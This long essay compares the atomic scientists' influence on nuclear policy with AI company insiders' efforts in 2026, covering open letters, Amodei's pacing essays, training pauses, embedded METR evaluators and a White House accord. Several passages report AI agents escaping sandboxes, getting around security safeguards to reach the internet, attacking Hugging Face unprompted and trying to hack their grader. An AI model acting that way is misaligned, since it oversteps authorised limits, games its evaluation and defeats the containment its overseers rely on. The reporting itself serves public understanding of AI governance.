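| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Limits underground tests to 150 kilotons | In force from 1990, with no known withdrawal |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions | Never in force |
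| New START, 2010 | Limits American and Russian long-range weapons | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, has expired. It allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has had some effect without being in force. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, found no technical reason for the United States to refuse the treaty, as long as a country could withdraw to protect its supreme national interest. The study helped persuade Clinton to sign in 1996, but the Senate refused to ratify. By von Hippel's count in March 2024, 177 states had ratified. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 particular countries ratify it, and several of them were still missing, including the United States,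 China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification a few months earlier. Even so, India and Pakistan had not tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and North Korea had not tested since 2017.

The secrecy that the scientists fought in 1946 has outlasted most of the treaties they supported. As of February 2026, the U.S. Code still barred the government from exchanging restricted data with other nations, apart from authorised exceptions, until there are effective international safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. Civilian control has also lasted. A president who wanted to end it would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas Bush only had to give Russia six months' notice to leave the ABM Treaty.

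## How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI companies

The atomic scientists' lasting successes came through governments, which owned the weapons and signed the treaties. Most people building the most capable AI systems work for private companies. Writers disagree about how much the nuclear case applies to these companies.

The nuclear comparison is popular inside the AI industry. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Szilard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI.

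### The case for the comparison

Ord studied the bomb because few transformative technologies have left such a full record. All five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one, so he could compare which obstacles stopped each programme. He also found that individuals profoundly affected how the weapon developed, which should encourage anyone hoping to influence a new technology.

One of Ord's lessons is that an AI developer's lead over its rivals would give it little time for safety research if it left most of that work until just before it built a very powerful system. As Hatz (2025) summarises the argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak about as fast as they did during the war, so rivals would stay close behind.

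In 2022 Ord listed several differences from the nuclear case, including that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons. He therefore hoped there would be no similar arms race. There now seems to be less reason for that hope. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) gives both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such language does harm.

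Others make a moral case for the comparison. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* points out that the bomb's makers saw almost from the start that science was advancing faster than society could limit it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that many of the supposed differences between the two cases are overstated, and concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. The historical record supports the claim that scientists had considerable influence over building the bomb, but not over its use.

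### The case against

Gibbons, writing on the defence site War on the Rocks, examines three parts of the analogy that she thinks other writers have neglected: command and control, safety, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. She sees some value in the comparison of command and control, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model. The harm from a model would come later, when people misused it on a large scale, but in both cases one person carries an enormous responsibility. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and several other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. She worries most that nuclear analogies push policy in the wrong direction when the American government needs time to deal with threats from advanced AI.

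The *Foreign Affairs* article also challenges the analogy by questioning how well nuclear governance worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. On this reading, luck accounts for much of the record that AI companies admire.

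The article also stresses that AI is a different kind of technology. According to the summary in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, inspectors can account for nuclear material, but people can copy, move and adapt a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed as a basis for policy, mainly because AI is general-purpose.

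Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance and found that many use it in ways that do not need a close match. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others take warnings from failures, such as that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

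This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, because Hatz finds a lesson in a nuclear policy whether or not it would work for AI. Most of the dispute is about institutions, such as whether AI needs its own IAEA, but someone who wants to change a chief executive's mind needs to know whether the conditions that defeated Bohr, Franck and Szilard still exist.

### Who owns the technology

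In 1945 the American government paid for the bomb, owned it and decided what to do with it. AI funding is now mostly private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in the United States was more than $109 billion in 2024.

Private ownership gives employees of AI companies more influence over their employer than Manhattan Project scientists had over theirs. Szilard's petition had to pass through a chain of officials, none of whom needed to keep him happy. A senior researcher at an AI company can often speak directly to the chief executive, who has to worry about losing good researchers.

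Employees of an AI company have less influence over the technology as a whole than the atomic scientists had, because several companies are developing it. In August 1945 only one country had atomic bombs, so one order from Truman could stop all atomic attacks. A chief executive who holds back a model can't stop competitors from releasing similar ones.

Governments can still set rules for all the companies in their territory, but they need help to do it. The Center for a New American Security (2025) reports that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Officials therefore depend on people from the industry, which gives insiders a chance to influence the rules, although their employers will want to use that chance too. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at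 home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Insiders may also have more influence at home, since the atomic scientists had much more success with Congress than with Stalin in 1946.

However, private control may not last. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes governments and AI companies as competing to set the rules for model access and deployment. One reader of the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* thought it highly unlikely that a government would stand aside once it saw human-level systems. If the state took over, company researchers could be in much the same position as Met Lab staff.

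### Whether the decision-maker understands the technology

Truman was not a scientist, and he had little patience with Oppenheimer. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, discusses the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which Truman calls Oppenheimer a "crybaby" after a meeting at the White House. The meeting did happen and was about as hostile as the film suggests. Truman used the word in later correspondence.

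Some heads of AI companies have technical training. Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company, and so was Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Altman's background is in start-ups and investment. An employee can warn a technically trained chief executive about a dangerous result without first explaining what it means. Wellerstein argues that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base, and a leader with technical training is less likely to misunderstand something so basic about AI.

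But a leader's expertise can also weaken an adviser's influence. Barak (2023) observes in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* that the American government approved the bomb project largely because of pen-and-paper calculations. It trusted the physicists about physics even while it spied on them because of their politics. A chief executive who can judge the science doesn't need to defer to staff, and has probably already heard the main arguments about risk. So insiders can report facts more easily to a technical leader, but they won't necessarily find it easier to change the leader's strategy.

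Heads of government still depend on experts to explain AI and can choose which experts to believe, as Truman did in the hydrogen bomb debate.

### Secrecy

Army security did more than almost anything else to isolate the atomic scientists. AI companies also guard their training methods and unreleased models, and employment contracts limit what staff can reveal. But the companies sell their products to the public, so the technology's existence is not secret. Employees can compare views with people at other companies, brief legislators and talk to journalists about risks in general. The atomic scientists could do this only after Hiroshima, and within a few months they had helped stop the May–Johnson bill. Greater openness therefore gives insiders considerably more influence.

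The nuclear precedent does not help those who want to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. When Szilard heard about fission in 1939, he planned to ask Enrico Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of the idea independently within about a week. Joliot-Curie's team refused to stay silent. In April it published a count of the neutrons that fission releases, which showed that a chain reaction was possible, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

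An AI researcher who wants to withhold a discovery faces similar odds, because people at several companies are working on closely related problems. Even a cooperative chief executive can keep only that company's results secret. Zaidi and Dafoe also warned that secrecy damages discussion inside an organisation and trust between rivals, so keeping a discovery secret could recreate some of the conditions that hurt the scientists in 1945.

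### Leaving and owning shares

Rotblat left Los Alamos without being able to say why. AI researchers can usually resign, explain their reasons in general terms, and join a competitor or start their own company. This makes a threat to leave much more credible than it was in 1945, especially from a group whose skills are hard to replace. But an employee who resigns loses access. The company also has one fewer objector, and the colleagues who remain may be more comfortable with its plans.

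Owning shares in the company complicates the choice. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders and employees together held $433 billion by the end of the first day of trading. An employee who expects a large payment has a strong reason to stay quiet until it arrives, though the money can then make it easier to resign. A person whose wealth depends on the company may also find it harder to believe that its main product is too dangerous to sell.

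Money could compromise independence in the nuclear case too. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin led the public case against missile defence in 1968. A review of Benjamin Wilson's history of the period, *Strange Stability* (2026), reports that both men held contracts with weapons makers and that later scientist-activists who admired them did not know this. Their technical objections were still correct, and the contracts did not stop them from opposing the system. An insider who holds shares in an AI company can also be right, but should expect outsiders to ask about the shares.

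The Los Alamos scientists had no shares to lose by leaving, yet nearly all of them stayed. *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* gives the example of Robert Wilson, who had joined on principle, fearing a German bomb, but only half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered. After the Trinity test he told Feynman they had made a terrible thing, and he later regretted having stayed. Being free to leave adds little to insiders' influence unless the people in charge believe someone will leave.

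### One decision or a series of releases

The atomic scientists cared most about the bomb's first use, and once it happened they could no longer influence it. AI companies release models repeatedly, so an employee who loses one argument may soon get another chance, with evidence about what the previous model did. Insiders can also ask for a standing rule, such as requiring that a particular test be completed before any release. Truman made a standing rule for the bomb only after Nagasaki, when he required his order for any further atomic attack.

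AI companies release models repeatedly, and this may be the most useful difference from the nuclear case for insiders. They can win small changes to a procedure more easily than a decision to abandon a project, and those who turn out to be right about one release will be more credible at the next.

Repeated releases can also make it harder for AI employees to influence decisions, because managers can treat each one as a minor improvement to a product already on sale rather than a decisive step. A company may also use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. And some releases cannot be undone. The *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by Gibbons finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to giving the public such a capable and adaptable tool. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,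 the model spreads cheaply and the developer cannot recall the copies. An AI employee has only one chance to influence a decision like this, much as Szilard had.

### Uranium and chips

Physical bottlenecks affect what a persuaded leader can deliver. The 1946 plan for international control was at least conceivable because every bomb needed uranium and a large plant. Ord writes that most countries found natural uranium fairly easily during the war, but the Soviet Union was short of it. According to the head of the Soviet programme, uranium captured in Germany brought the programme's first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

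Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI. Hatz describes research by Sastry and colleagues, who think governments could use chips to regulate AI because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Haydn Belfield, who wrote about the mistaken race against Germany and is now at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would allow powerful chips only in countries with good enough domestic regulation.

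Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Someone who copies a trained model can also avoid the controls on the hardware used to train it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Better methods could weaken the hardware bottleneck further, as gas centrifuges did for uranium. Barak expects improvements in hardware, engineering and algorithms to make capable AI much cheaper to build.

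Insiders who advise governments gain some influence from the chips, because they can propose a control that officials could enforce. Their advantage is smaller than the Acheson–Lilienthal board's was, and it will probably shrink. There is still a good argument for preparing early. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends doing the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Seismologists had methods ready when Gorbachev became willing to let Americans monitor Soviet tests. Hatz also cites Baker's finding that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear ones, provided that inspectors concentrated on chips and researchers developed the methods in advance.

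### Whether anyone can see the harm coming

Physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb before they built one. The Franck committee's figure was too low, but nobody involved doubted that the weapon would be terrible if it worked. Barak contrasts this with AI, where researchers can predict near-term scores on particular tests fairly well but struggle to predict what a future system will be able to do in the world. He worries that people rely on polls of scientists instead, which give a false impression of precision.

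AI may also cause a different kind of harm. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, compares the threat to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Slow or indirect damage is harder to blame on a single release. The *Foreign Affairs* article adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported models that left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These reports alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had not caused large-scale damage.

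Uncertainty about harm lowers an insider's influence, because a leader who wants to go ahead can usually find a respected researcher who is less worried. AI today is better compared with the bomb before Hiroshima than after it. In June 1945, Franck and his colleagues had no explosion to point to either, and the public did not know there was a danger. AI employees, however, can show their managers what an existing model did in a test, and repeat the test in front of them. That is better evidence of present behaviour than Franck had, though it may be a poor guide to the next system.

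### Becoming the decision-maker

Some people who feared AI have done what Burja and Lerangis's argument suggests and put themselves in charge. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably… lead to the end of the world", and within months he helped found OpenAI, according to Common Dreams. Elon Musk, another founder, has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

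The best argument that this is an improvement on 1945 is that people who take the danger seriously can now act on it without asking anyone's permission. Szilard had no power to delay the bombing of Hiroshima, but a founder who controls a company can postpone a release, pay for safety research and decide which tests a model must pass. A founder also has something to offer when speaking to a president. Barak thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. If he is right that whatever can be built eventually will be, a worried person who stays out of AI companies gives up this authority and gains little.

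Critics can answer that founders control their companies but not the race between them, and that founding another company makes the race worse. Belfield made a similar criticism of the physicists who urged a bomb programme out of fear of Germany. Using a model that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A company founded to be careful could contribute to both problems.

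Competition also limits what founders can do with their authority. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes the rival companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be safer if everyone slowed down, as Amodei has urged, but each has to assume that the others might cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks the Cold War powers did so through deterrence. He doubts that AI is stable enough for this, and prefers to compare the companies to two drivers racing towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve.

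Investors add to the pressure because they have paid for expensive computers and expect a return. A founder who delays too long may lose money, staff or control of the company. A chief executive has to justify spending to investors much more often than Byrnes expected to justify the bomb's cost to Congress.

A further, democratic objection is that Truman had been elected vice-president and could be voted out, while no voter chose the heads of the AI companies. Gibbons's comparison with sole launch authority is a problem for the view that the solution is to put the right person in charge. Good intentions are also a weak safeguard. Nielsen believes that Oppenheimer acted partly out of fear of the Nazis and partly out of personal ambition, and he takes the Manhattan Project as a warning that caring and courage can lead to very bad outcomes.

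On balance, founding a company works better than trying to persuade leaders when the decision is one that a single company can make alone. It does much less to limit the speed of the whole industry, and may have increased it. A founder's position is closer to Truman's in 1946 than to Szilard's, with real power at home but no way to make a rival accept controls. Few people can found a company, and most employees of the new one still have to persuade whoever runs it.

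## What AI insiders have obtained so far

Between July and early December 2026, people inside AI companies tried several times to slow their industry down or put it under outside supervision. They won statements of support from other leaders, and several companies paused training or held back a model for a time. They had much less success in getting binding rules, which would last longer than either.

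Three of these attempts made requests that can be compared with those of the 1940s.

| Attempt | Request | Channel | Timing | Who had to agree | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | American support for tools to slow AI if necessary | Public letter, with company backing | Two weeks after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face | The US government, then other governments | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |
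| Dario Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators, shared limits on the pace of AI, and international coordination | Public essay by a chief executive | Two months after the attack | Each company for the evaluators, governments for most of the rest | Evaluators at Anthropic; President Trump rejected a slowdown |
| Scientists' appeal, October | An international body for containment standards and incident reports | Open letter | Two weeks after a voluntary White House accord | Many governments | No such body |

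### The employees' letter

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked Washington to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AI research done by AI systems). Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

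The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later counted 1,324. They included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that both companies had endorsed the letter by the next day. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

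Szilard's petition had to pass through officials who disagreed with it, whereas some of the employees' bosses signed the 2026 letter. Their signatures gave it a much better chance of reaching the US government, but also make it poor evidence that employees can change an employer's mind. The request was addressed to the government, so the companies could endorse it without changing anything they did.

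The signatories also offered a version of the rivalry explanation. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This constraint is real, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather keep going. Four months later, however, Anthropic delayed a model on its own.

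An earlier letter had much less support from the industry's leaders. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter did not affect the industry's pace. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, an appeal can come too early for anyone to make good use of the extra time, whereas the atomic scientists are usually criticized for speaking too late.

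### A resignation, an essay and the President's refusal

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. Unlike Rotblat in 1944, he could say publicly why he was leaving. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that an insider's shares influenced his warning. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

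Amodei published his essay on 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two other reasons for his decision. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Coxon may have made the public more receptive to the essay, but there is no evidence yet that he prompted it.

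"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

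He committed Anthropic only to the first. Some forms of the second were legally difficult without government support, and the third was a matter for governments.

Other company heads quickly supported him. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right," but did not promise to do anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

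Trump rejected a slowdown and, by Alberto's account, said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance, a complaint similar to the Soviet government's about the Baruch Plan. Amodei had given Chinese readers some reason to see it that way. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and did not want any slowdown to let it overtake the United States.

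Alberto compares the episode to Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman. The comparison fits the request to the President, since Amodei had access to the White House but no authority over national policy. But it leaves out that Amodei ran a company and could slow down part of the industry himself.

The episode also counts against the view that the atomic scientists failed mainly because they were divided. The heads of several rival companies publicly agreed with Amodei in principle, and Trump still refused. However, the pressure lasted only a few days, and nobody knows what a longer effort might have achieved. Later in September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline was a much smaller step than a shared slowdown, and there is no public evidence of who persuaded Trump to agree to it.

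### Training pauses and the incidents before them

The companies did more than express support. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their work on new models.

OpenAI acted first, pausing some training in August and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

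Anthropic then halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on set tasks. It did so after agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Later in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet, so the August pause had evidently not solved the problem.

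In each of these cases, an incident explains the pause better than persuasion does. The companies had heard arguments about loss of control for years without pausing, then paused within weeks of seeing their own systems do something unauthorised. Employees may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted or what they covered, but the public record does not show it.

In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Employees probably mattered more in this case than in the pauses, because somebody inside the company had to run the tests and report a bad result before the model reached the public.

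Anthropic's latest delay is the best candidate for persuasion. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. He stressed that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the details:

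- The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.
- Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following.
- Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, to make the weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.
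- Smaller research runs continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

Still, Amodei made the decision, and he had been worried about AI for a decade. There is no sign that a subordinate or outside adviser persuaded him. His September essay named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down, so an incident contributed to this decision too, though less directly. The case supports Burja and Lerangis's advice to become the person who decides, at least for decisions that one company can make alone.

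Some observers suspected commercial motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, asked in September whether the companies were pausing for safety or making a strategic retreat. Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's first essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that binds its competitors. It is less clear what Anthropic gains by delaying its own model while others carry on, and Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81.3 billion. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same announcement before the sale.

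### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, once included a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

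This was a severe test of whether a voluntary promise can last. The company had made caution part of its identity, yet competition was enough to end the pledge, even with Amodei still in charge.

Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a model that no pledge obliged it to delay. The written pledge was a poor guide to what the company would do. Employees who had worked to get it adopted could not rely on it, and those dismayed by its removal might have been too pessimistic about the next decision. Both decisions depended on what the people in charge wanted at the time. So did Roosevelt's encouragement of Bohr, which lasted less than a month.

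Amodei's new commitments have the same weakness. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

The embedded evaluators may be harder to remove quietly. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks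 and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

Those terms took some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly set out what it wanted from developers, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. So outsiders with a useful skill may have won better terms from a company that had already committed itself in public and needed them to accept.

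Other evaluators got less. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Critics also question whether METR can do the job. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure behind them. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

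OpenAI's matching commitment was still only a promise in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after refusing a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several executives who attended but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

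In the one-page accord, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

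The accord only partly matches Amodei's essay. It includes outside evaluation, which was his first step, although a company could satisfy this term with an auditor who has far less access than METR. It doesn't address the pace of AI, the point of both the essay and the employees' letter. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

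Trump therefore took the part of the insiders' advice that did not conflict with winning a race against China. Like Roosevelt's approval of the bomb project, this fits the idea that leaders take advice that serves their existing aims. The accord is weak evidence of persuasion, because the companies had their own reasons to prefer policing themselves and the recent incidents had pressured the government to be seen acting.

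The accord had not lapsed by 3 December, when officials met the six companies and announced some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a first board review by the same day. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The industry will also write the standards by which it is judged. None of the deadlines has arrived, so it is too early to say whether the accord changes what any company does.

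### Calls for binding rules

About 400 scientists from 34 countries thought voluntary commitments were not enough. In an open letter of 13 October, they asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, and to keep and eventually publish a register of serious incidents. They also asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments, and to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible.

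This request was much smaller than the one in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The proposed body would set standards and collect reports but own nothing. It is closer to the IAEA than to the Atomic Development Authority, which may help its chances.

So far governments have not taken up the appeal. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. A government that wants to reject the appeal can therefore cite an expert of equal standing, as Truman could in the hydrogen bomb debate. But the appeal is only seven weeks old. The UN General Assembly took more than five months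 after Hiroshima just to create a commission to discuss atomic energy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published with the announcement of Anthropic's delay, Amodei also set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general power to pace the frontier. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that most companies complied. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

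Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time. Both leading companies were now asking for restrictions on themselves, though different ones.

Some people who want stronger rules are unimpressed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that the safety practices it hopes to spread are still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's staff may also be divided. Lotz cites an Axios report that some employees now believe humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that view and disputed the reporting. If staff are divided, a leader who asks what the experts think will get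 more than one answer.

By early December neither the letters nor the essays had led to a federal law. The states have led on regulation, and the companies' critics and allies are now arguing about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas.

Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for new restrictions are growing. The atomic scientists did better once they could take their case to Congress. But in 1945 they were trying to stop a bill, so delay helped them. Supporters of AI limits need Congress to pass a bill, and then they need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
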